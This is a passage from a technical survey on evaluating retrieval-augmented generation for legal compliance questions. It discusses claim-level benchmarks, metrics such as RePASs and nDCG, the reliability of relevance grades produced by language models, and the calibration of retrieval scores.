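| Articles given to Qwen3.6-35B | Claim F1, ordinary prompt | Claim F1, RefWalk's form |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten from the search | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| Only the right articles | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| Right articles plus related distractors | 40.9 | 43.1 |

Perfect retrieval raised the score by only 6.3 points with the ordinary prompt and 3.8 with the form, and the score remained far below 100. The Korean questions often require the generator to combine a duty, a condition and a threshold from different documents, and it can fail to do this even when it receives all of them. In Legal RAG Bench, one passage usually contains the whole answer, so a capable generator that receives that passage has little else to work out.

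Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Claim F1 penalises correct claims that are missing from the reference answer, and Ju and Lee don't report what a human expert would score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than Qwen3.6-35B, reached only 41.7 with either method on retrieved articles. If the generator's ability were the main limit, a stronger model should have gained more. RefWalk also scored lower on the agency's questions (33.1) than on the generated ones (43.6), although the agency's questions need fewer provisions.

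*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) evaluates retrieval and answer generation separately. Its test, ClaimRAG-LAW, has 149 English questions on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 French questions on Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 generated the questions and a legal expert checked them. The researchers combined two retrievers with four generators and retrieved ten passages per question.

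On the GDPR, BM25 retrieved support for 82% to 86% of the claims in the reference answers, compared with 65% to 67% for E5-Mistral, an embedding model. Das and colleagues conclude that BM25 is consistently better, but their French results don't support this. In those results, BM25's figure was about 65% in the runs with two of the generators and about 91% in the runs with the other two, while E5-Mistral's stayed close to 80%. Retrieval happens before the generator receives anything, so the choice of generator should not change BM25's figure this much. Something else may have differed between the runs.

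Their breakdown of the answers suggests that partly relevant passages cause more problems than irrelevant ones. With BM25 and GPT-5 on the GDPR, 49.6% of the claims in the answers matched the reference answer. Another 47.5% did not match it but had support in a relevant passage, and 1.4% came from an irrelevant passage. The remaining 1.5% had no support in any passage. Das and colleagues interpret the 47.5% as a sign that generators misread or over-generalise relevant text.

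However, a claim that follows from a passage of the GDPR can be correct even if the reference answer omits it. For example, an answer to the gas-supply question could include the notification duty in Article 27(3), which would be correct but unnecessary. The 47.5% therefore includes both errors and unnecessary detail, and a compliance team would have to read the answers to separate them.

Automated checks are weakest at detecting answers that contradict the law. Das and colleagues compared the labels from their GPT-4-based checking program with a legal expert's. The program detected 1 of 7 contradictory claims on the GDPR and 8 of 24 on the civil code, and most of the contradictions it reported were false alarms. The samples are small, but they justify caution about any score that depends on detecting contradictions automatically.

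### A score that hardly falls without retrieval

RePASs, the score that Deußer and colleagues used for answers about the Abu Dhabi rules, depends on such a check. It needs no reference answer. A small language model compares each sentence *a* of the answer with each sentence *p* of the retrieved passages and estimates the probability that *p* implies *a* and the probability that it contradicts *a*. The support score *E* and the contradiction score *C* use the highest probability for each answer sentence and average over all *N* sentences:

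$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\max_j P_{\text{implies}}(p_j,a_i)\qquad C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\max_j P_{\text{contradicts}}(p_j,a_i)$$

Another model picks out the *M* passage sentences that state obligations. The coverage score *O* is the share of these obligations *o* that some sentence of the answer expresses with a probability above 0.7:

$$O=\frac{1}{M}\sum_k \mathbf{1}\left[\max_l P_{\text{implies}}(o_k,a_l)>0.7\right]$$

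The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. RePASs then combines the three parts with the formula from the previous section, (*E* − *C* + *O* + 1)/3.

To find out how much retrieval contributed, Deußer and colleagues gave two models the same questions without any passages. They then scored these "closed-book" answers against the passages the retriever would have supplied.

| Model | Passages | Support *E* | Contradiction *C* | Obligations covered *O* | RePASs |
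|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retrieved | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Teuken-7B | None | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| Teuken-7B | Retrieved | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |

Both models score only 0.011 lower without retrieved passages than with the full retrieval pipeline. But when the researchers read the answers written without passages, they found plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing.

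With retrieved passages, Qwen's answers covered more obligations, which added 0.132 to the sum in the formula, and were slightly better supported, which added 0.011. But their contradiction score also rose by 0.108, which cancelled most of the gain. The formula favors vague answers. A sentence such as "firms must maintain adequate controls" contradicts almost nothing, and at least one of the ten passages usually contains a sentence that implies it. An answer that commits to a specific rule, deadline or threshold gives the checking model more to mark as a contradiction, rightly or wrongly.

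The closed-book runs covered 132 questions for Qwen and 89 for Teuken, while the runs with retrieval covered 150, so the exact difference is uncertain. The study's highest RePASs, 0.735 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, is also hard to interpret. The model scored this high because it listed nearly every obligation in the passages, but its support was low and its contradiction score was among the highest.

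Deußer and colleagues recommend against ranking systems by RePASs alone and suggest always reporting a closed-book result beside it. They see the main benefit of retrieval as being able to trace an answer to a provision, which RePASs does not measure. The limits of RePASs do not affect their retriever results, because they measured those against marked passages.

### Checking the evidence itself

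Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, present AuditKIT, a software library with seven checks that test the evidence without using a language model to judge it. The checks compare a record of what the system did with a prepared test case and a dated copy of the documents. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Check | What has to be true | Example |
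|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence | The search retrieved at least one full set of sufficient documents | Article 27(1) and Annex III, point 2, for the impact assessment |
| Evidence kept | That set was still in the final prompt | No cutoff removed the annex |
| Current documents | No retrieved document was out of date on the day of the decision | Not the superseded definition of a safety component |
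| Access rights | The user was allowed to see every retrieved document | No files from another client |
| Citations | The cited text exists and supports the answer | Article 27(1) contains the exemption |
| Numbers | The figures in the answer are right | The correct spending threshold |
| Abstention | The system declined to answer exactly when the documents could not answer the question | A refusal for the canteen question, but not for the gas-supply question |

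The first two checks show where a failure occurred. If the annex was among the search results but not in the prompt, the team should change the cutoff or the reranker, and a better embedding model would not help. The abstention check keeps a system from scoring well by always answering or by refusing too often.

If the record lacks the information for a check, AuditKIT reports "unknown" and leaves the case out of the average. For example, a system that does not log its final prompt gets "unknown" for whether it kept the evidence, because a zero would wrongly suggest that the evidence had been lost.

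Someone still has to prepare the test cases, including every sufficient set of documents and the date on which the answer must be correct. For layered rules, this is the same difficult work Ju and Lee did for their reference sets. Arora and colleagues have not yet reported results for these seven checks on compliance questions. Their retrieval study used six general-knowledge questions and standard search measures.

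## What do graded relevance judgments add?

A binary label can mark Article 27(1) and Article 27(3) as equally relevant, even though the first answers most of the question about the gas contractor's impact assessment and the second is merely on the topic. Grades distinguish the two. They also show whether a retriever places the best passages first, and they let a developer decide after the labelling how strictly to define relevance. Language models can now grade thousands of passages cheaply. Their grades work well for comparing retrievers but are much less reliable for any single passage.

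### From yes-or-no labels to scales

Researchers compare search systems using a test collection, which consists of documents, questions and relevance judgments. The approach goes back to Cyril Cleverdon's experiments at Cranfield in the 1960s. According to Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, it makes the simplifying assumptions that a document is either relevant to a question or not, that relevance means being on the same topic, and that one document's relevance does not depend on any other's.

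Soboroff works at NIST, the US standards institute that runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly test of search systems. NIST's assessors can't read millions of documents for every question, so they judge only a pool of the highest-ranked results from the participating systems. The scoring treats everything outside the pool as irrelevant. Even with pooling, judging a typical TREC task takes six people two to four weeks.

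With binary labels, ranking an excellent document above a barely relevant one doesn't improve a system's score. In 2002, Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen proposed measures based on "cumulated gain" to fix this. Each result adds a gain that depends on its grade, and results further down the list count for less.

TREC's RAG tasks use graded scales. The table compares the 2024 scale from *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) with the 2025 scale from *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 questions, called narratives, are several sentences long, and the organisers split each one into simpler sub-narratives.

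| Grade | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-relevant: "has nothing to do with the query" | Irrelevant: unrelated to the narrative |
| 1 | Related: on the subject, but without "any part of an answer" | Related: general information, nothing specific |
| 2 | Highly relevant: a partial or complete answer, but unclear or "hidden amongst extraneous information" | Relevant: answers one sub-narrative |
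| 3 | Perfectly relevant: "dedicated to the query", with a partial or complete answer | Highly relevant: answers two or three sub-narratives |
| 4 | (not used) | Perfectly relevant: answers four or more sub-narratives |

Above grade 1, the 2024 scale grades a passage on how focused it is on the question, while the 2025 scale grades it on how many parts of the question it answers. A short provision that answers one narrow point could get the top grade in 2024 but only a 2 in 2025. Neither scale measures whether the answer would be wrong without the passage.

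### How nDCG uses the grades

The usual measure for graded judgments is nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. Torkian and Zhou (2026), in *Carolina Guide*, use a common version for their RAG system on university policy:

$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}\qquad\text{nDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k\text{ of the ideal order}}$$

Here *rel* is the grade of the passage in place *i*. Grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give gains of 0, 1, 3 and 7. The logarithm reduces the gain to 63% in second place and 50% in third. Dividing by the score of the ideal order, which lists the passages from highest grade to lowest, gives a perfect ranking a score of 1.

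Suppose one retriever returns passages with grades 3, 1 and 0, and another returns the same passages in the order 1, 3, 0. If a developer counts grades of 1 and above as relevant, both lists have relevant passages in the first two places, so they tie on recall, mean reciprocal rank and every other binary measure. But the first list has a DCG of 7 + 0.63 = 7.63, which is the ideal, while the second has 1 + 7 × 0.63 = 5.42, giving it an nDCG of 0.71.

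The size of that penalty depends on the gain formula. If the gain equaled the grade, the second list would score 0.80. The exponential version gives a passage with the top grade seven times the gain of one with the lowest relevant grade. That weighting may suit a person who reads only the first result, but a compliance answer may depend on a passage that looks minor.

### Grading the gas-supply passages

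The following grades illustrate how a grader could apply the 2024 scale to the question of whether the gas contractor needs an impact assessment.

| Provision | Grade when read alone | Grade when read with Article 27(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27(1), the duty and its exemption | 3 | 3 |
| Annex III, point 2, the list that includes gas supply | 1 | 2 |
| Article 27(3), notifying the authority of the results | 1 | 1 |
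| Article 50, telling people they are dealing with AI | 0 | 0 |

The annex by itself is only related to the subject, but when read with Article 27(1), it contains part of the answer. That part is hidden among other kinds of infrastructure, so the annex fits grade 2.

If a retriever ranks Article 27(1) first, Article 27(3) second, the annex third and Article 50 last, its nDCG is 1.00 with the first set of grades and 0.97 with the second. The corrected grade makes little difference to the score as long as the annex is near the top.

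### How the cut changes the verdict

Grades let a developer apply several definitions of relevance to the same labels. Torkian and Zhou's test of the Carolina Guide, which answers questions about policy at the University of South Carolina, shows how much the choice of definition matters. For each of 90 questions, a university advisor graded the ten passages the system returned as 0 (not relevant), 1 (marginal), 2 (relevant) or 3 (highly relevant).

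| Lowest grade that counts as relevant | Questions with at least one such passage in the first ten | Such passages per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.254 |
| 2 | 98.9% | 1.244 |
| 3 | 13.3% | 0.133 |

Torkian and Zhou use grade 2 as their main cutoff. They attribute the drop at grade 3 to a shortage of passages that answer a question fully. One clear source is often enough for a student who asks about a deadline. A compliance team that needed a full answer in a single passage would find one for only 12 of the 90 questions. The labels don't show whether combining passages would fully answer the other 78.

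Multiplying the averages by 90 also shows how the advisor used the scale. About 113 passages got at least a 1, 112 got at least a 2, and 12 got a 3. So the 900 labels include about 787 zeros, a single 1, 100 twos and 12 threes. In practice, the advisor made a yes-or-no choice and occasionally gave a top grade. A four-point scale adds little information if graders hardly use one of its levels.

The reported nDCG of 0.548 doesn't fit these figures. A relevant passage came first for every question, all twelve passages graded 3 were in first place, and there were only about 23 other relevant passages. By Torkian and Zhou's definition, the average should be above 0.9. A value near 0.55 would make sense if their program had compared every list with an ideal list that had a grade 3 in first place, even when the best passage available was a 2. Comparing nDCG values from different studies requires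 knowing what ranking each study treated as ideal.

The results come from an easy search task. The corpus has 16 documents and 264 passages, about a fiftieth the size of the Abu Dhabi corpus, and Torkian and Zhou developed the questions while tuning the system. The search considers up to 20 passages that meet the refusal threshold of 0.15, which they chose using development questions. In a separate test of 30 questions, only one had no matching content. The system refused to answer it, but a single case is weak evidence that the threshold works.

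### Writing down what counts as relevant

Two careful graders can disagree because they interpret the question differently. *DIRAS* (Ni, Schimanski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from company climate reports. An analyst asks what processes a firm uses to identify climate-related risks, and a passage describes a management system with certificates for quality, environmental protection and workplace safety. One grader may reason that environmental risks include climate risks, while another may object that many environmental problems, such as water pollution, have nothing to do with the climate.

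Their solution is to write a definition of relevance for each question, which explains what the question means and lists examples of relevant information. GPT-4 drafted the definitions, and an expert on climate reporting found that the drafts showed a good understanding of the field.

DIRAS then trains a small model to apply such definitions:

1. An embedding model ranks the passages for each training question. The program samples equally from the top results and from the rest, so the training data includes passages that a search would miss.
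2. GPT-4 reads the question, the definition and one passage. It answers "yes" or "no" to whether the passage helps, and gives its confidence in that answer.
3. A small open model trains on these examples until it can give similar answers itself.
4. For a new passage, the program takes the probability that the small model assigns to its "yes" or "no" and uses it as a relevance score.

The small model gives a binary verdict with a continuous score, and a partly relevant passage should score near the middle. The model takes little enough compute to run on every pair of question and passage, so it can help find evidence that a search missed. People can usually label only the passages a search has already returned.

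Ni and colleagues tested the models on 660 question-passage pairs from reports not used in training. Two annotators labelled each passage as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant, and an expert settled disagreements. In the table, "verdict" is the F1 score for the yes-or-no answers. "Ranking" combines nDCG with mean average precision. "Doubtful cases" measures how well a model's low confidence identifies the passages that people found hard to label. All scores are out of 100.

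| Model | Verdict | Ranking | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without definitions | 84.1 | 87.6 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4 with definitions | 86.3 | 88.5 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), trained with DIRAS | 82.1 | 89.2 | 41.6 |
| OpenAI's larger embedding model | – | 69.4 | – |

The definitions helped GPT-4 most with doubtful cases. The small model ranked passages as well as GPT-4 but was worse at the yes-or-no verdict and much worse at recognising doubtful cases. GPT-4 did badly when given a few labelled examples instead of a definition.

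People also found the middle grade difficult. The two annotators' Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.68 overall but only 0.13 on which passages were partially relevant. A model is unlikely to learn a consistent middle grade from labels this inconsistent.

A second test used ClimRetrieve, in which analysts had graded 595 useful passages from climate reports on a scale of 1 to 3. Ranking these passages by usefulness is harder than separating them from irrelevant text. The DIRAS model had an nDCG of 76.6, compared with 76.3 for the embedding model and 71.0 for a random order. The random score is high because every passage was relevant to some extent. The differences were larger among the first five results, where DIRAS scored 67.2, the embedding model 63.1 and a random order 50.9.

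The most useful result for compliance is that a model found relevant passages that people had overlooked. The ClimRetrieve analysts labelled only passages that looked promising, and the dataset treated everything else as irrelevant. Ni and colleagues sampled 200 cases where their model disagreed with the dataset and had a person label them again. The person agreed with the model 91% of the time when it was more than 95% confident that a supposedly irrelevant passage was relevant, but only 48% of the time when its confidence was lower. A compliance team could use such a model to find provisions missing from its reference answers, with a lawyer checking the suggestions.

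Ni and colleagues did not test legal texts, but the gas-supply question shows how a definition of relevance could help. Under such a definition, a passage might count as relevant if it states a duty, a condition or an exception, or lists the cases to which one applies. A grader reading only Annex III would then have a reason to score it above 1. The definition would have to be general, because its writer might not know that the exemption exists.

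They also advise against passing on a fixed number of passages, because the amount of relevant text varies widely from question to question. A program could instead pass on every passage above a chosen relevance score, but this works only if the score means the same thing for every question.

### Grading passages, facts and citations

The TREC 2025 RAG track judged search results and answers separately. Its corpus has about 114 million web passages. GPT-4.1 models drafted up to ten sub-narratives for each query, which the track calls a narrative, and people reviewed them. One narrative is about the social impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion, business and training. A passage that dealt only with sport's effect on society received a relevance grade of 2, while one that also covered pay, business and the popularity of different sports received a 4.

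The organisers extracted facts from the relevant passages and marked as vital those that a good answer must include. They then scored each answer by the share of vital facts it stated in full. For citations, assessors checked each sentence against the first passage it cited and recorded full support (1 point), partial support (0.5) or no support (0). If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one without a citation, it earns 1.5 points, which averages 0.75 over the two cited sentences and 0.50 over all three.

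Some systems did well on one measure and badly on the other. The system with the best-supported sentences scored 0.84 for support but stated only 6% of the vital facts. The system that stated the most vital facts, 39%, scored 0.36 for support. The averages cover slightly different sets of questions, but that can't explain such a large gap. A compliance team that checked only citations would have preferred the first system, despite its omissions.

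The 2025 track also asked participants to grade passages automatically. Five groups submitted 36 sets of grades for comparison with those of NIST's assessors. The best sets reached an "agreement fraction" of 0.30 to 0.34. Upadhyay and colleagues describe the comparison as pairwise agreement but give no formula. The fraction is presumably the share of passages that received the same grade from the participant and the assessor.

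Which automatic grader looks best depends on the measure of agreement. Cohen's kappa was at most 0.21. One set of automatic grades had an agreement fraction of 0.32 but a kappa of only 0.01, barely better than chance. A program can get such a result by giving the most common grade to most passages. GPT-4.1's grades had a lower agreement fraction, 0.21, but one of the highest kappas, 0.19.

### Can a language model write the answer key?

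These results for single passages are weak, but the results for whole systems are strong. When the track's organisers combined the grades of several language models, this produced much the same ranking of retrieval systems as the assessors' grades did, with the same top two.

The method comes from Microsoft's Bing, which has used language models to judge search results since late 2022. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) reproduced it in *UMBRELA*, an open-source tool. *UMBRELA* prompts a model to consider what the user probably wants, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to grade the passage from 0 to 3.

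TREC tested UMBRELA, which uses GPT-4o to grade passages, in 2024 on 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. Ranking the systems by UMBRELA's grades gave much the same order as ranking them by the assessors' grades, on both nDCG and recall. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that automatic grades can replace manual ones for ranking systems. They also tried having people correct the model's grades, or grade only the passages that the model had not rejected. This cut the number of passages people had to read by about 40% compared with fully manual grading, but brought the rankings no closer to the manual ones.

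UMBRELA graded more leniently than the human assessors. On the 27 questions that the assessors graded from scratch, they gave a 0 to about half of the passages, while UMBRELA gave a 0 to about a third. If a model raises every system's scores equally, the systems' order hardly changes.

Soboroff objects to using a model's grades as the answer key. A measure such as nDCG gives its highest score to a list that matches the key, so a system loses points for finding a relevant passage that the key marks as irrelevant. He argues that no system can therefore appear better than the model that produced the key, and that newer models would seem worse wherever they corrected an older model's mistakes.

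Suppose a model grading results for the gas-supply question gives Annex III a 0, Article 27(1) a 3 and Article 27(3) a 1. A retriever that ranks the annex second and Article 27(3) third gets an nDCG of 0.98, while one that ranks the annex last gets 1.00, even though the first ranking is better.

Soboroff also notes that grading and retrieval are the same task, since both predict which passages are relevant. If a model were an excellent judge, developers would use it as the search system, and the evaluation would then compare the model with itself. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) considers two replies. The judge may be too expensive to run as a search system, or it may have information that the search system lacks. The first reply fails if the same model also reranks a few candidates, which is affordable in many RAG pipelines. The second is stronger, and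 Soboroff accepts a version of it when he allows that a model trained on human judgments of the test questions could produce a useful answer key.

Human judgments also set a ceiling, as Soboroff acknowledges, and they contain mistakes. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on whether cited passages supported an answer. The two gave the same label 56% of the time. For a study of the disagreements, an independent person rejudged 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07). So when a model disagrees with a human label, the model is not always wrong.

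Soboroff cites research by Alaofi and colleagues, who found that models often judged an irrelevant passage relevant when it contained words from the question. This mistake matters for rulebooks, where many provisions share their wording.

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, try to make a model's grades easier to check. Their method asks for four separate grades from 0 to 3:

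- exactness, or how precisely the passage answers the question
- coverage, or how much of the passage deals with it
- topicality, or whether the passage is about the whole question and not just one word of it
- contextual fit, or whether it supplies useful background.

A second prompt combines the scores for each criterion into one grade. A reviewer can see, for instance, that Annex III scored low on exactness but higher on contextual fit. A compliance team could add its own criterion, such as whether a provision might limit or define another rule.

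With a small Llama model, the method produced a ranking of search systems almost identical to the one based on human grades, with a correlation of 0.99. But only 39% of its 4,412 grades matched the human ones. In another 1,009 cases, its grade was off by at least two levels, and 92% of those grades were too lenient.

For someone selecting passages, the pattern of errors matters more than the average. In Farzi and Dietz's counts, people graded 1,185 passages 2 or higher. The model gave 1,034 of those (87%) a 2 or higher, but it did the same for 1,612 passages that people had graded 0 or 1. Used as a filter with that cutoff, the model would keep most of the useful passages along with a larger number of poor ones. It would also discard 13% of the useful passages, and one of those could contain an exception to a rule.

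The dispute looks less stark when the two uses of grades are considered separately. The TREC results support using a model's grades to compare retrievers across many questions, at least when the retrievers don't depend on the same model. A reference answer for a compliance question requires trusting the model's grade for a particular provision, which those results don't support. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) takes a stricter position. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may match people's grades more closely, but Soboroff's argument about the ceiling would still apply.

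### When a needed passage is missing

Even with perfect grades, each passage is still judged separately. Graded judgments therefore rely on the Cranfield assumption that one document's relevance does not depend on another's, which fails for Article 27(1) and Annex III.

nDCG inherits the problem. The table uses the grades from earlier in this section that took Article 27(1) into account: 3 for Article 27(1), 2 for the annex, 1 for Article 27(3) and 0 for Article 50.

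| First three passages, in order | nDCG | Contains the text needed to apply the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27(1), Annex III point 2, Article 27(3) | 1.00 | Yes |
| Article 27(1), Article 27(3), Article 50 | 0.81 | No |
| Article 27(3), Annex III point 2, Article 27(1) | 0.68 | Yes |

The second list scores higher than the third even though it lacks the annex. That may be reasonable for a person who reads from the top and stops early. But a generator receives all three passages in one prompt, so a missing passage does more harm than a poor order.

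The score is even more misleading if nobody has graded the annex. The ideal order then contains only Article 27(1) and Article 27(3), and the second list gets a perfect 1.00. Torkian and Zhou calculate the ideal order from the ten passages the system returned, so a provision the search missed cannot lower the score. TREC's pools reduce this risk by combining the results of many systems, but a passage that every system ranks low stays outside the pool.

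The sub-narratives in the 2025 track come closer to testing completeness, because they show which parts of a question an answer has left out. But someone has to list those parts first, and nothing would prompt a model working from the question alone to include the gas-supply exemption, just as with GeoRAG's sub-questions. Full evidence coverage, the measure from the Korean test, checks for a complete set of provisions, but only against a list that someone has already compiled by following the references from one rule to the next.

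## Can a retrieval score be read as a probability of relevance?

A raw retrieval score can't be read as a probability of relevance, because a score of 0.8 can mean a good match for one question and a poor match for another. Developers can use labelled questions to convert scores into probabilities, but these are right only on average, and only for the definition of relevance used in the labels. A compliance team that mainly wants to avoid missing provisions can instead use the labelled questions to directly choose a cutoff with a known failure rate, which holds as long as new questions resemble the labelled ones.

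### Ranking needs only the order

According to the probability ranking principle, a search works best when it lists documents from most to least likely to be relevant. If a person reads the first *k* results, the expected number of relevant documents among them is the sum of their probabilities of relevance. That sum is largest when the *k* documents most likely to be relevant come first.

Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions. The main problem he found was that it treats each document independently of the rest. Suppose a pipeline retrieves two passages for the question about the gas contractor's impact assessment. Article 27(1) and a guidance page that repeats it each have a 90% chance of being relevant, and Annex III, point 2, has a 60% chance. A pipeline that follows the principle selects the article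 and the guidance page, because the expected number of relevant passages is 1.8 for that pair and only 1.5 for the article and the annex. But only the article and the annex together show that gas supply is exempt.

A score can also mix how relevant a passage is with how likely it is to be relevant. Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, concluded that neither is an adequate basis for ranking by itself. Suppose one passage certainly deserves a grade of 1, while another has a 40% chance of a 3 and otherwise gets a 0. The first is more likely to be relevant at all, but the second has the higher expected grade, 1.2 compared with 1.0.

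Doubling every score or adding 10 to each leaves a ranking unchanged. As Xu and colleagues note, ranking is about the relative order of documents, so many training methods compare passages instead of predicting each one's label. The size of a score matters when a program applies a minimum score or combines scores from several models. In *CREST*, Javdan, Krishnamoorthy and Baysal (2025) searched old fault reports at the telecoms company Ericsson, using separate models for different parts of a report, such as the fault's description and impact. They point out that combining such scores is more meaningful when each one matches the observed chance of relevance.

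### Measuring calibration

Scores are calibrated if they agree with observed frequencies, so that 80% of the passages scored 0.8 are relevant. The usual measure of the disagreement is expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the passages into groups with similar scores and computes

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|r_b-p_b\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of passages in group *b*, *N* is the total number, *r* is the share of the group that is relevant, and *p* is the group's average score.

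Suppose 100 passages have scores near 0.9, but only 60 are relevant. Another 300 have scores near 0.2, and 60 of those are relevant. The gap between the score and the fraction of relevant passages is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second. The first group contains a quarter of the passages, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

That figure is low despite a large error among the passages most likely to reach the prompt. Adding 9,600 irrelevant passages with scores near zero would reduce the ECE to 0.003 without correcting any of the high scores. A program that scored each of the original 400 passages 0.3 would have an ECE of zero, because 120 of them are relevant, but it could not rank them. A developer therefore needs to check the high-scoring group separately and also use a ranking measure.

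In *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models* (2021), Penha and Hauff found that rankers based on the language model BERT were not robustly calibrated when choosing the next reply in a conversation. Versions that produced a range of possible scores were better calibrated, and their uncertainty helped identify conversations that had no suitable reply. Rerankers have since become much larger, but a basic cause of poor calibration is how developers train them.

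### Training leaves the level of the scores open

The contrastive loss depends on the gold passage's share of the exponentials of all the scores. Adding a constant *c* to every score for a question leaves this share unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{s^++c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+c}}=\frac{e^c\,e^{s^+}}{e^c\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\frac{e^{s^+}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The sums here run over all the passages, including the gold one. In the earlier training example, the four passages had scores of 2, 1, 1 and −1, and the gold passage's share was 0.56. Scores of 7, 6, 6 and 4 give the same share and the same loss. But a developer who used σ to turn the gold passage's score into a number between 0 and 1 would get 0.88 in the first case and 0.999 in the second.

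The loss doesn't favor one overall level of scores over another, so scores can be high for one question and low for the next. The same weights produce the scores for all questions, though, which may keep the levels fairly close. Training that also compares each passage with several questions ties the levels together. Cosines can't rise above 1, which limits the differences, but the best passage can still have a cosine of 0.82 for one question and 0.55 for another, even when the evidence is equally good.

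A share is not a probability of relevance, because the shares for a question always add up to 1. If a search returns ten financial rules for the canteen question, at least one has a share of 0.10 or more, even if none of them is relevant. The gas-supply question needs six provisions, and they can't all have a high share because their shares add up to at most 1.

Some losses do fix the level of the scores. The graded loss that Tsirigotis and colleagues used applies σ to each score separately, so adding 5 to every score would change the loss. However, the level then depends on the mix of relevant and irrelevant passages in the training data. Suppose one training passage in four is relevant, and the model learns to give accurate probabilities for that mix. If only one passage in 1,000 is relevant in real searches, a passage scored 0.5 has about a 0.3% chance of being relevant, assuming that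 relevant and irrelevant passages otherwise look the same as in training. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) gives both the loss functions and the sampling of training examples as reasons why ranking scores are often miscalibrated.

### Converting scores into probabilities

A developer can leave the model unchanged and fit a function that converts its scores to probabilities. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (Tae and Lee, 2026) describes several such methods, all of which need a separate set of labelled examples.

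Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, *T*, before the conversion. Platt scaling multiplies the score by *a* and also adds a constant *b*:

$$p_{\text{temperature}}=\sigma(s/T)\qquad p_{\text{Platt}}=\sigma(as+b)$$

The table uses invented data in which 60% of passages scoring 4 are relevant, compared with 5% of those scoring −4.

| Raw score | Share relevant | σ of the raw score | Temperature scaling, *T* = 9.9 | Platt scaling, *a* = 0.42, *b* = −1.27 |
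|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −4 | 5% | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Temperature scaling always turns a score of zero into a probability of 0.5 and treats positive and negative scores symmetrically, so it can match the high scores only by getting the low ones badly wrong. Platt scaling can also shift the whole curve, so a score of zero need not become 0.5.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of relevance never falls as the score rises. If four equally large groups, ordered from the lowest scores to the highest, have relevant shares of 10%, 40%, 30% and 80%, the method merges the middle two, which are out of order, and assigns probabilities of 10%, 35%, 35% and 80%. Because it is more flexible, it needs more labels than fitting a curve with one or two parameters.

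The labelled set must contain irrelevant passages in the same proportion as the search results. A team could run real questions through the search and have a lawyer label every passage returned. If 60% of the labelled passages in a score range are relevant, the standard error of that share is about 11 percentage points with 20 passages and about 3.5 points with 200. Passages returned for the same question tend to be related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

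A retrieval score converted to a probability can only predict the kind of label used to fit the conversion. If that conversion used the ObliQA labels for the Abu Dhabi rules, the estimated probability would be too low for any exception that nobody marked as relevant.

All three methods also use the same conversion for every question. Suppose passages with a score of 3 are relevant 90% of the time for one type of question and 30% for another. If each type supplies half of these passages, the conversion assigns both a 60% probability of relevance, which is correct on average but too low for the first type and too high for the second.

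LinkedIn's calibration model uses other information along with the score. One version estimates the outcome separately for each of the first 25 positions in the results. In job search, this improved how well the model distinguished clicked results from others, from 0.670 to 0.710, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A compliance team has far fewer clicks to learn from, and a click on a provision does not show that the provision governs the case.

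### Calibrated preferences, verdicts and rankings

Calibration results for rerankers often concern something other than the probability that a passage is relevant. *DecisionRank* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested whether a reranker's preferences between two passages are calibrated. Its rerankers were trained on a larger model's rankings, and they read a question with up to 100 passages and score them all in one step. On web-search questions from TREC, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 64.3 out of 100 on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, while its 27-billion-parameter teacher scored 63.0.

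For two passages *i* and *j* with different human grades, the model's probability that *i* is the better one is

$$P(i\text{ better than }j)=\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

Scores of 3 and 1 therefore give a confidence of 0.88 that the first passage is more relevant. Wu and colleagues grouped pairs of passages by the difference in their scores and checked how often the preferred passage had the higher grade. The small models had a lower calibration error than their teachers on both the TREC questions and BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning. On BRIGHT, they were also better calibrated than two rerankers that score each passage separately, and about as well calibrated as Jev, a commercial model.

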